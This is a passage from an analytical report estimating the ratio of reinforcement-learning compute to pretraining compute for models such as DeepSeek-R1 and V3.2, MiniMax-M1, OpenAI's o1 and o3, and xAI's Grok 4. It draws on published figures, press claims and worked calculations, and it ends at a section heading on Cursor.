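The saving is harder to see for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Its RL took 140,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together, excluding data creation. Its ratio of RL to pretraining is so low mainly because Meta's pretraining run used more than 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's. Nvidia probably did use fewer attempts, because its model uses nearly seven times as many parameters per token as R1, but GPU-hours alone can't confirm this.

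The low ratios also leave out the training of the teacher models. Nvidia fine-tuned on answers from R1, which had itself been trained with RL, and Epoch AI reports that Phi-4-reasoning's examples came from OpenAI's o3-mini. Adding all of R1's 147,000 hours to Nvidia's own would raise Llama-Nemotron Ultra's ratio to only 0.9%. o3-mini's RL could well have been far larger than Phi-4-reasoning's, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

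A company whose model is already the best available can't rely on this shortcut in the same way, because it has no stronger teacher to copy. It can still learn from its own specialised models, as DeepSeek later did. Nvidia found that fine-tuning brought its model close to R1, and RL then took it past R1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Nvidia left out this RL stage for its smaller models, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers had worked better than RL at that size in its early experiments.

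Some RL stages are still small. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists the Nvidia H200 GPU-hours used in each stage. Continued pretraining used about 35,100, SFT 17,205 and RL 763. RL used 2.2% as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining and less than a twentieth as many as SFT. The released model had gone through only 40 RL steps. These figures leave out failed runs and experiments. Counting the base model's original pretraining would make the ratio of RL to pretraining even lower.

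### MiniMax-M1

The Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-M1, whose development centred on RL, in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the whole RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. The run therefore used about 258,000 GPU-hours (512 × 21 × 24), about 75% more than DeepSeek's total for R1. The cost works out to about $2.07 per GPU-hour, a typical rent for the chips alone, so it probably excludes the ordinary servers that ran code for the model's software engineering tasks.

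The amount of pretraining compute is less clear. MiniMax started from an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, with 45.9 billion active parameters, and continued its pretraining on another 7.5 trillion tokens. This stage took 6 × 4.59e10 × 7.5e12 = 2.1e24 FLOP. If MiniMax's chips had worked as fast as DeepSeek's did on V3, this would have taken about 1.7 million H800-hours, and RL would come to 15% of that. The ratio of RL to total pretraining must be lower, since MiniMax had already pretrained the earlier model. If that first round used as much compute as the continued one, the ratio would be about 8%.

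The run would come to 1.6e22 FLOP, or 0.8% of the continued pretraining, at R1-Zero's rate of work per chip, and 1.4e23 FLOP, or 7%, at 15% utilization. The higher figure is possible because MiniMax designed its model to generate long answers with little compute. Most of its layers use a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to length. MiniMax calculates that the model needs about a quarter of the FLOP that R1 would need to generate 100,000 tokens.

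MiniMax also changed the RL algorithm, to one called CISPO. Common algorithms ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. In MiniMax's early trials, these were often the rare words a model uses when it starts to question its own reasoning. CISPO limits the weight of such tokens but still uses all of them in training. In a test on a different model, which had 32 billion parameters, CISPO matched a competing algorithm in half as many steps.

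Improvements like these weaken the link between RL compute and results. A developer who halves the number of steps may report a lower RL share for the same gain, or use the saved compute for more training. MiniMax had a reason to stress the run's low cost, since efficiency was its paper's main claim. The company mentions a technical problem that kept rewards from rising until engineers fixed it, and the price of the successful run does not include the cost of finding such problems.

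### DeepSeek-V3.2 passes 10%

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, by contrast emphasizes how much compute DeepSeek used, reporting "a post-training computational budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". It argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers invested too little in post-training.

The report describes in general terms where the compute went. DeepSeek first used large-scale RL to train a separate specialist from the same base model for each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. After fine-tuning on this data, the final model came close to the specialists' performance, and thousands of further RL steps closed most of the remaining gap. For tool-use tasks, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000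 prompts.

The sentence with the 10% figure doesn't give a unit, and the figure covers all post-training. The description of the stages doesn't divide the budget between RL and fine-tuning, or between the specialists and the final model. The word "exceeding" also makes the figure only a lower limit. The RL ratio could therefore be a little below 10% or well above it.

The sentence also does not define "pre-training cost". DeepSeek built V3.2 by taking a model descended from V3 and continuing its pretraining on about 946 billion tokens, roughly 6% of V3's original total. If the company had meant only this continued stage, 10% would be about 17,000 H800-hours, far less than it used for R1 and probably too little for large-scale RL on six specialists. It more likely meant V3's original pretraining, 10% of which is 266,000 H800-hours, or 3.3e23 FLOP.

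If DeepSeek meant GPU-hours, the post-training budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, which is at least 1.8 times R1's total and slightly more than MiniMax-M1's. At the speeds discussed so far, which range from a twentieth to a little under half of pretraining's, 10% of pretraining's hours would correspond to between 0.5% and 4% of its FLOP. If DeepSeek meant FLOP, the same speeds would imply that post-training took between about a quarter and twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

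The V3.2 figure more plausibly refers to GPU-hours, or their equivalent in dollars. The report uses the word "cost", and DeepSeek priced R1's training in H800-hours at $2 each. V3.2's report prices running the model in the same way. On this reading, DeepSeek's ratio roughly doubled in a year, from about 5% to more than 10%. The comparison is loose because the R1 figure covers particular runs, while the V3.2 figure covers a whole post-training programme.

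### The cases side by side

| Release | Model | What the figure covers | Amount | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | RL and data creation | 147,000 H800-hours | V3 pretraining | 5.5% |
| January 2025 | R1-Zero alone | RL | 0.6–1.6e22 FLOP (inferred) | V3 pretraining | 0.2–0.5% |
| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL for reasoning | 140,000 H100-hours | Llama 3.1 405B's training | 0.45% |
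| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | RL | 4e19 FLOP (estimated) | Phi-4 pretraining | under 0.01% |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | RL | 258,000 H800-hours | Continued pretraining, estimated hours | 15%; lower with all pretraining |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Not stated | "Pre-training cost" | over 10% |
| October 2026 | Indic-first model | RL | 763 H200-hours | Continued pretraining | 2.2% |

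The absolute amounts of RL compute for the larger models are more comparable than the ratios in this table, and they grew only modestly during 2025. RL took around 140,000 GPU-hours each for R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 258,000 for MiniMax-M1, and probably at least 266,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The ratios do not form a single series. They vary much more, from under 1% to perhaps 15%, mostly because the models' pretraining runs differed so much in size.

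These amounts leave out most of what the companies spent on research. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

None of the counted models used nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining, even measured in chip time. The evidence for large open models ends in December 2025, before Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4, so it cannot show how much their developers have raised RL compute since. Other companies can also train open models further. Cursor, which makes coding software, has reported that post-training took a much higher share of compute in the models it built on the open Kimi K2.5.

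## OpenAI's chart of a tenfold increase from o1 to o3

Unlike the developers of these open models, OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to calculate its RL compute. Its main disclosure is a graph comparing two of its reasoning models, o1 and its successor o3, which it showed in the livestream launching o3 on 16 April 2025. The graph plots scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, against training compute on a logarithmic scale. It puts the final version of o3 at ten times the training compute of o1.

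The graph also shows how earlier versions of both models scored. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, interprets it as showing a 1,000-fold increase in training compute for o1, followed by a further tenfold increase for o3. Over the whole range, the score rises from about 26% to 88%.

OpenAI also described the increase in words. In Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, a machine-made transcript of the livestream, a researcher says the company used "more than 10 times the training compute" of o1 to produce o3. In its written announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) claimed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when it answers. These versions are roughly consistent, although "more than 10 times" makes ten a lower limit and "an order of magnitude" is approximate. None includes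 an absolute amount in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

### Why the axis probably shows RL compute

OpenAI did not specify which training compute the graph shows. If the axis covers all training compute, including pretraining, o3 took ten times as much as o1. If it covers only RL, the total may hardly have changed.

Epoch AI argued for the second reading. The earliest version of o1 on the graph used four orders of magnitude less compute than the final o3, yet it scored about 25% on AIME, a contest that leading models struggled with until late 2024. A model with so little total training compute would probably do badly on AIME.

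A rough estimate supports this. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's pretraining compute, so this estimate assumes 3e25 FLOP for each. If o3's RL added a fifth to that, its total would be 3.6e25 FLOP, and the earliest o1 point would be at 3.6e21. That is about one ninetieth of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, a far weaker model than o1. A much smaller network might make better use of so little compute, as Epoch AI noted, but it would not be an early version of the full-sized o1.

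Epoch AI's other argument is that developers finish pretraining before they start RL, so every version of o1 that had begun RL had already completed pretraining. If the graph's axis showed total compute, a version with almost no RL would be at 3e25 FLOP, and one that used as much compute for RL as for pretraining would be at 6e25. All the points would fit within a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's graph spans a factor of 10,000. To fill that range with total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 that stopped at different, mostly very early, stages of pretraining.

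The RL reading avoids this problem. If o3's RL took 6e24 FLOP, the earliest point is at 6e20 FLOP. For a model with 100 billion active parameters (also an assumption), that is enough compute for about 750 million tokens, or 75,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Microsoft used 46,080 attempts for all of Phi-4-reasoning's RL, so a developer could well have tested a model at that stage.

Remarks by OpenAI's staff also suggest this. Epoch AI wrote that the presenters did not clarify any details beyond the graph itself, but in the transcript, just after the tenfold figure, a speaker recalled the predictable gains from scaling up pretraining in the GPT series. The speaker said the goal now was to do the same with RL, and that more RL compute was bringing similar gains. OpenAI's written announcement likewise describes retracing the scaling path "this time in RL".

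An older graph offers a further check. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs, one showing AIME scores rising with training compute and the other with the compute used to answer. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, discussed the first graph in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *9 Years to AGI?* (2025). According to a Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he said the training was RL.

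Ord measured that graph and found that a hundredfold increase in training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points for each factor of ten. On the o3 graph, the score rises 62 points over four factors of ten, or 15.5 for each. The similar slopes suggest that the compute axes of the two graphs show the same quantity. However, the graphs aren't independent, because both cover o1's training. OpenAI also used a different version of AIME for the o3 graph.

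SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement does not confirm this. If it is true, a tenfold increase in total compute would mean that o3's RL used at least nine times as much compute as its pretraining. Nobody quoted in these sources suggested a ratio close to that for o3.

The RL reading is therefore very likely correct, but it is still an inference, which the press reported as fact. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* summarized Epoch AI's analysis and said OpenAI had stated that o3 had ten times as much "reasoning compute" as o1, although OpenAI's term was "training compute".

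### What else the factor of ten could include

Epoch AI cautions that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for its reasoning models. Even if the axis shows RL compute, the figure may include experiments and failed runs. The spoken claim is consistent with this, because the compute "to produce" o3 could mean the compute for the whole project. If that total grew tenfold while the final run's share of it fell from a half to a quarter, the final run's compute would have grown only fivefold.

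The graph itself is harder to read this way. Its points appear to be successive stages in each model's training, and the natural quantity to plot at each stage is the compute the model has received so far. Compute from failed experiments does not belong to any particular stage.

OpenAI could also have measured chip time instead of FLOP. The two would give the same multiplier if the chips worked equally fast in both runs, but that is doubtful. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, which it had not done with its earlier reasoning models. In one programming test, o3 used its virtual machine 37 times per problem on average, and sometimes more than 100 times. If attempts during training were similar, chips may have sat idle while programs ran. Long attempts are also slow to generate. If o3's utilization was 10% and o1's was 15%, ten times the GPU-hours on the same chips would mean only 6.7 times the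 FLOP. Chips with twice the peak rate would double the FLOP for the same hours and utilization.

A smaller ambiguity is whether OpenAI started o3's RL from o1's weights or from a base model. If it started from o1's weights, the tenfold total would include o1's own RL, and the new training would be nine times as large as o1's. Otherwise, the whole amount would be new.

These alternatives could plausibly put the multiplier for the final run between 5 and 20. This uncertainty affects the estimate of the RL share much less than not knowing the starting value does.

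### The missing starting value

If both models had the same amount of pretraining, ten times the RL compute means ten times the ratio of RL to pretraining. That holds whether the ratio rose from 0.1% to 1% or from 10% to 100%. The table shows four possible starting values, with pretraining again at an assumed 3e25 FLOP:

| o1's RL (assumed) | o1's ratio | o3's RL | o3's ratio | o3's RL share | Increase in total compute from o1 to o3 |
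|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | 0.03% | 1e23 FLOP | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 6e22 FLOP | 0.2% | 6e23 FLOP | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6e23 FLOP | 2% | 6e24 FLOP | 20% | 17% | 18% |
| 3e24 FLOP | 10% | 3e25 FLOP | 100% | 50% | 82% |

OpenAI's graph fits all four rows of the table equally well. Ord assumes about 1e25 FLOP for the pretraining of such models, which would triple every ratio in the table. If o1 used 6e23 FLOP of RL, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute would then be 6% for o1 and 60% for o3.

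The 6e23 FLOP figure is Epoch AI's now obsolete estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The revised figure for R1-Zero, 0.6e22 to 1.6e22 FLOP, is close to the value in the first row. However, o1's RL could still have used as much as 6e23 FLOP.

There are good reasons to think o1's RL took more compute than R1's. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably the bigger model, since it cost much more to run. With five times R1's active parameters and the same number of tokens, o1's RL would have taken 3e22 to 8e22 FLOP, which is close to the figure in the second row. OpenAI may also have used far more tokens. DeepSeek had less compute and so more reason to economize, but OpenAI had worked on reasoning models for longer, so it might have been more efficient. The similar test scores of R1 and o1 don't settle the question, because Phi-4-reasoning also scored well after very little RL.

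### Statements about early RL spending

In January 2025, when OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, gave some indication of the starting value. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay about the success of R1, he wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players". He added that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

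Amodei did not attach the $0.1 million and $1 million figures to any model. Epoch AI was unsure whether they were estimates of real training costs or a general illustration, and it presumed that his view of other companies was a guess informed by Anthropic's own data. The increase from o1 to o3 was also tenfold, but that alone does not show that his figures refer to those models.

The sums are still useful as an order of magnitude. Amodei also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. RL spending of $0.1 million to $1 million would be between 0.3% and 3% of an assumed $30 million training cost.

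The corresponding range in FLOP is probably lower. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 5e23 FLOP per $1 million. R1-Zero's chips ran at a twentieth to an eighth of the pretraining rate, so $1 million spent on similar RL would buy only 2.5e22 to 6e22 FLOP. That is 0.1% to 0.2% of a pretraining total of 3e25 FLOP.

Amodei's essay made a political argument, that R1 did not undermine the case for American controls on chip exports to China, and the low cost of early RL helped him explain how DeepSeek had caught up. But his claim has held up in the one case that outsiders can check. He wrote that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, and eight months later DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, well within his range. His view that R1 and o1 were of similar scale is weaker evidence, because he had no access to OpenAI's accounts.

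Ord's estimate is close to these figures. He wrote in November 2025 that the first reasoning models had a total training cost of "something like 1.01x" that of the base model, so RL added about 1%. In his example, applying OpenAI's tenfold multiplier raises the total for o3 to 1.1 times pretraining. The increase from o1 to o3 would then have raised the total training cost by only about 9%, and RL's share of that total from about 1% to 9%.

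Ord presents the 1.01 as a rough figure without deriving it, and the example for o3 is explicitly conditional. He reports a widespread belief that o3's RL still used much less compute than pretraining, but notes that companies are reluctant to publish the amounts. His figure is best taken as an informed outsider's summary of such beliefs, and it adds no separate measurement to Amodei's statement and Epoch AI's analysis.

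Roberts's talk, from May 2025, gives an insider's view of the order of events. His chart of pretraining and RL compute showed only pretraining for GPT-4o, some RL for o1 and perhaps a little more for o3. It placed a large amount of RL compute at some point in the future, and RL's dominance later still. Roberts said the chart was schematic but right in its direction, so its bars can't be used to estimate amounts, but it suggests that RL compute had not yet matched pretraining compute with o3. He contrasted OpenAI's plan for RL to dominate with an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which showed pretraining as a large cake and RL as the cherry on top.

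SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2025, reproduced Roberts's chart to show the direction the companies wanted to take. It described their current spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

All these statements count against the last row of the table, in which o3's RL compute equals its pretraining compute. They are consistent with RL compute of roughly 0.1% to 2% of pretraining compute for o1, and therefore 1% to 20% for o3. The range is wide because it rests on a few informed opinions and one open model, whereas the tenfold multiplier comes from OpenAI itself. The starting value also determines how long tenfold increases could continue. If o3 was near the top of its range, one more would have taken RL compute past pretraining compute.

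### No published multiplier after o3

OpenAI does not appear to have published an RL multiplier for any later model. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its announcement gave no multiplier for o4-mini.

One obstacle to a similar graph was that AIME had become too easy. The line through the o1 and o3 points reaches 100% within another tenfold increase in training compute, and o4-mini already scored 99.5% on the 2025 contest when given a programming tool. A new graph would have needed a harder test, and Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for other benchmarks.

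Ord tried to estimate how much RL compute grew from o3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, by comparing how many tokens each model needs to reach a given score. On OpenAI's published curves, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score, so he treated a threefold reduction in tokens as the typical effect of ten times more RL compute. He then found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on a programming test and a science test, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute.

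The inference is weak because it applies a rule drawn from one pair of models to the next. Better training data, a better algorithm or a different base model could save as many tokens without any extra RL. OpenAI credited algorithmic advances even for o3, so the first threefold saving may not have come from compute alone. If Ord's further factor of ten were right, and GPT-5 had the same pretraining compute as o3, its RL compute would be 20% of its pretraining compute in the second row of the table and 200% in the third.

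## xAI's claim that Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining

Twelve weeks after OpenAI showed its o3 graph, Elon Musk's company xAI made a bolder claim about RL in its launch livestream for the reasoning model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The livestream opened with a slide comparing the training compute of successive Grok models. The slide showed equal bars for Grok 4's pretraining and RL, and the pretraining bar matched Grok 3's.

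Taken literally, the slide put the ratio of RL to pretraining compute at 1, far above anything outsiders had counted for an open model. But xAI didn't say whether the bars stood for FLOP, chip time or money. RL's share of the FLOP would be 50% if the bars stood for FLOP, but could be 17% or less on another reading.

### xAI's wording and the press's

xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), makes a weaker claim than the slide. It says that xAI used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale", which could mean that RL used as much total compute as pretraining, or only that it used as many chips at once. The announcement does not say that the two stages were equal, and it gives no figures for FLOP, GPU-hours or cost.

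Press coverage stated the claim more firmly than xAI did. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a summary of a talk show, reports "equal spending on pre-training and reinforcement learning". xAI's announcement mentions neither an equal amount nor a sum of money.

xAI also wrote that the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", without specifying the earlier run. The Information took this to mean ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applies the factor to all of Grok 4's training. The Information's version fits the announcement best, because the sentence comes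 at the end of a passage about RL that begins with Grok 3. Ba had no access to his rivals' accounts.

Musk made the most ambitious version of the claim at the launch, where he said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again to Grok 4, for "100 times more training than Grok 2". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0e25 FLOP, so a hundredfold increase would be 3e27. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s would need about 14 months for that, but xAI released Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 3. Musk's statement makes sense only if the first factor of ten refers to pretraining and the second to RL, in which case multiplying them doesn't give the growth of any actual quantity.

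It is also unclear whether the tenfold increase includes the sixfold gain in training compute efficiency that xAI reported. If it does, the actual RL compute less than doubled. But xAI presents the gain as one of the things that made the larger run possible, so the two factors are probably separate.

### What the bars could measure

xAI's claim is hardest to meet if it means equal FLOP, since RL usually does much less arithmetic per GPU-hour than pretraining. Equal chip time is easier to achieve, and it would be a natural measure for a company with one main cluster, which knows how many weeks the cluster spent on each stage.

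If xAI counted only its GPUs, equal cost would mean almost equal chip time. If it also counted data and the ordinary servers that run tools, RL would have had less chip time than pretraining. These additional costs may have been substantial. xAI describes a "massive data collection effort" that extended its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more subjects, and it trained Grok 4 to use a code interpreter and a web browser.

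The slide may also not have been drawn to scale, and nothing xAI has published rules this out. It was part of a product launch, the factors of ten are round numbers, and the written announcement doesn't repeat the claim that RL compute matched pretraining compute. If it wasn't to scale, the slide would show only that RL had become a large part of training.

### The size of Grok 3's pretraining

Any attempt to put numbers on the slide has to start with Grok 3, whose pretraining is better documented. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports that it took ten times the compute of Grok 2's, on 100,000 H100s. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 3e26 FLOP. A calculation from the hardware gives about the same result, assuming a run of three months at 40% utilization:

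100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds = 3.2e26 FLOP

Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6e26 FLOP. It draws on training time, available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. R&D World, a trade publication, puts Grok 3's training at around 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips. To do 4.6e26 FLOP in that time, H100s would have to run at 65% of their 16-bit peak, well above the usual 30–50%, or at 32% of their 8-bit peak. The gap between 3e26 and 4.6e26 may therefore come largely from different assumptions about the number format.

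Grok 4 may have the same base model as Grok 3. The slide showed the same amount of pretraining for both models, and xAI charged the same prices for them. In its announcement, xAI said it had scaled up pretraining for Grok 3 and RL for Grok 4, and it mentioned no new pretraining run. lifearchitect (2025) wrote in *The Memo* that xAI had prioritized RL over a significant increase in pretraining. However, xAI could have trained a new base model of similar size with similar compute.

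The ratio on the slide would be about the same whether xAI reused the base or trained a similar one. But if xAI reused it, almost all the training done after Grok 3 was RL, and the "50%" depends on counting pretraining that xAI had already done as part of Grok 4. The method of counting a reused base can therefore change the RL share more than any measurement of the RL itself.

### Converting equal chip time to FLOP

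Shortly after the launch, one outside commentator argued that xAI was almost certainly comparing chip time, and that RL used only about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining. For example, if pretraining ran on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization, it took about 3e26 FLOP. If RL used as many chips for as long but performed a fifth as many FLOP, it took about 6e25 FLOP at 8% utilization. RL's share of the combined total would then be 50% in GPU-hours and 17% in FLOP.

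The factor of five came from xAI's prices for Grok 4. The company charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens to use the model through its API. Reading input uses the chips much as pretraining does, while generating output uses them as an RL rollout does. A provider pays for chip time whether or not the chips are doing useful arithmetic, so if prices follow costs, an output token takes five times as much chip time as an input token for the same arithmetic.

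The price gap covers only generation. RL also includes weight updates, which run over finished text, as pretraining does. By the usual count, updates make up 6 of every 8 operations in RL, and generation makes up the other 2. If updates run at pretraining's speed and generation at a fifth of it, the 2 generation operations take as long as 10 update operations. All 8 operations then take as long as 16 would in pretraining, so RL as a whole runs at half pretraining's speed. With equal chip time, the ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP would be 0.5, not 0.2.

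Discarding rollouts before the update would lower this ratio somewhat, to 0.38 if xAI trained on only half the tokens it generated. If every token were used, generation would have to run at one-seventeenth the speed of the updates for the whole stage to run at a fifth of pretraining's speed.

Prices are also an uncertain guide to costs. A 1-to-5 price ratio is fairly common among AI companies and may be partly convention, and TBPN Digest describes pressure on developers to lower prices towards commodity rates. Generating text for customers also differs from generating it for training. Providers can batch only so many requests together while customers wait for answers. Training can use larger batches because nobody is waiting for a particular rollout, but long rollouts can leave chips idle.

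The speeds discussed earlier for other systems offer an alternative to the price gap. In typical academic set-ups, generation runs at about a ninth of the speed of the updates, which puts RL as a whole at a third of pretraining's speed. The commentator who proposed the factor of five later used three to four. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was much slower, at an eighth to a twentieth of its base model's pretraining rate. The table applies these speeds to Grok 4, assuming equal chip time and a pretraining total of 3e26 FLOP:

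| Basis for RL's speed | Speed relative to pretraining | RL compute | Ratio in FLOP | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same utilization in both stages | 1 | 3e26 | 1 | 50% |
| Price gap, applied to generation only | 1/2 | 1.5e26 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Academic measurements | 1/3 | 1e26 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Price gap, applied to all of RL | 1/5 | 6e25 | 0.2 | 17% |
| R1-Zero | 1/8 to 1/20 | 1.5e25 to 3.8e25 | 0.05 to 0.13 | 5–11% |

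Grok 4's size is a reason to expect slow generation. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists it at 1.7 trillion parameters, although xAI has not disclosed details of the architecture. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 1.7 terabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, so xAI would have had to spread each copy of the model over at least three servers. Links between servers are slower than links inside them. xAI's efficiency work may have offset some of any slowdown.

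A ratio of 0.2 to 0.5 therefore seems a reasonable guess if RL and pretraining had equal chip time. The original 0.2 is still within that range, though the price gap alone suggests a higher number.

### How much RL Colossus could have run

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Colossus had 100,000 GPUs when it came online in September 2024 and that, according to xAI, it passed 200,000 in May 2025. Grok 4 launched 142 days after Grok 3. Matching Grok 3's reported 200 million GPU-hours would have taken 83 days on 100,000 chips or 42 days on 200,000. xAI could therefore have matched it between the launches, even with part of the cluster running experiments or serving users.

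Matching pretraining in FLOP would have been much harder. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running RL for all 142 days would have needed an average utilization of 12% to reach 3e26 FLOP. If RL took two months, the cluster would have needed 29%, close to what developers achieve in pretraining. Utilization for R1-Zero was about 2–4% of its chips' 16-bit peak. With Epoch AI's higher estimate for Grok 3, the utilization needed over the full 142 days rises to 19%.

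Despite these figures, Grok 4's RL could still have matched its pretraining in FLOP, because xAI could have started the RL before Grok 3's launch or used faster 8-bit arithmetic. But the figures assume 200,000 chips throughout, and Colossus reached that number only in May. Matching pretraining in FLOP would have required an exceptionally efficient run on nearly all of xAI's hardware, while matching it in chip time would have required only several weeks of the cluster.

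The tenfold claim offers another check. If Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining and was ten times as large as Grok 3's, then Grok 3's RL was about a tenth of Grok 4's pretraining. In chip time, that is 20 million GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on 100,000 chips, which is easy to believe. In FLOP, it is 3e25, as much as Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 2's training.

That would have been a very large amount of RL for a model released in February 2025. It is five times the 6e24 FLOP that OpenAI's o3 would have needed to reach a ratio of 20%, which is near the top of the plausible range for that model. The description of Grok 3's training does not suggest RL on that scale either. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the RL used mainly mathematics and coding problems. xAI did not disclose the methods or the amount of RL, so its claim of a tenfold increase, like OpenAI's, has no published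 starting value.

The chip-time reading is more plausible. It also fits what xAI said about tools, since GPUs can sit idle while programs and web searches run, and that waiting still counts as chip time.

### Epoch AI's total for Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. Its database counts the pretraining of any base model a developer reuses, so this total should include Grok 3's pretraining if Grok 4 shares its base. Subtracting the 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3's pretraining leaves only 4e25 FLOP for everything else, or 0.09 times the pretraining compute. If RL had used as much compute as pretraining, the total would be 9.2e26 FLOP.

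Taken at face value, the two estimates are inconsistent with parity in either FLOP or chip time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which at about $2 an hour cost $490 million. If Grok 3's pretraining used 200 million of those hours, 46 million remain for RL, or 0.23 times as many. Equal chip time would bring the total to about 400 million hours and $800 million.

But subtracting the Grok 3 figure from Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is almost useless as a test. Epoch AI derived the Grok 4 figure from what is known about Grok 3's training resources and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training, so the subtraction mostly recovers that assumption. Epoch AI also warns that its Grok 4 estimates are significantly uncertain because they rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

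"About 5e26" could mean anything from 4.5e26 to 5.5e26, so rounding alone could put the remainder anywhere from zero to 9e25. The higher figure would give a ratio of 0.2. The possible errors in the estimates are far larger, since even Epoch AI's most confident category allows for a factor of three in either direction.

A fairer test is to ask what total each reading of the slide predicts. For equal chip time, the table uses the range of 0.2 to 0.5 for the ratio in FLOP:

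| Estimate of pretraining | Total with equal chip time | Total with equal FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3e26 | 3.6e26 to 4.5e26 | 6e26 |
| 4.6e26 | 5.5e26 to 6.9e26 | 9.2e26 |

All of these totals are within a factor of two of 5e26, so Epoch AI's figure is compatible with either reading, and also with a slide that exaggerated RL considerably. The constraints on chips and time are better evidence against equal FLOP than the published total is.

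Even the lowest of these estimates implies a very large RL run by the standards of early 2025. The 46 million chip-hours left over from Epoch AI's total are more than 300 times what DeepSeek reported for R1, and at $2 an hour they would cost about $92 million. If RL used as much chip time as pretraining, it would have cost roughly $400 million. Amodei wrote in January that companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, and xAI may have reached that level within six months.

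### Later Grok models

xAI promised in the Grok 4 announcement to keep scaling RL "to unprecedented levels", but it does not appear to have published an RL-to-pretraining ratio or an RL total for any later model. Early reports about Grok 5 concentrated on hardware. R&D World described training on Colossus 2, a cluster of more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing about a gigawatt, and a delay beyond the launch originally planned for the end of 2025. It gave no figure for RL.

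xAI has given the order of the stages for one later base model, V9-Medium, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. Supplementary training on data from the coding company Cursor came before fine-tuning, which was under way when xAI gave this account, and RL was due to begin a few days later. This says nothing about how much compute each stage received.

Newer hardware could also change how many FLOP each GPU-hour yields. Nvidia's GB200 systems connect 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of fast memory between them, enough to hold several copies of a 1.7-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Generating text on one of these systems should waste less of the chips' time than spreading the work over several H100 servers. If xAI used these systems and spent the same share of GPU-hours on RL as it did for Grok 4, RL's share of the FLOP would probably rise.

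## Cursor's reports of post-training compute above pretraining

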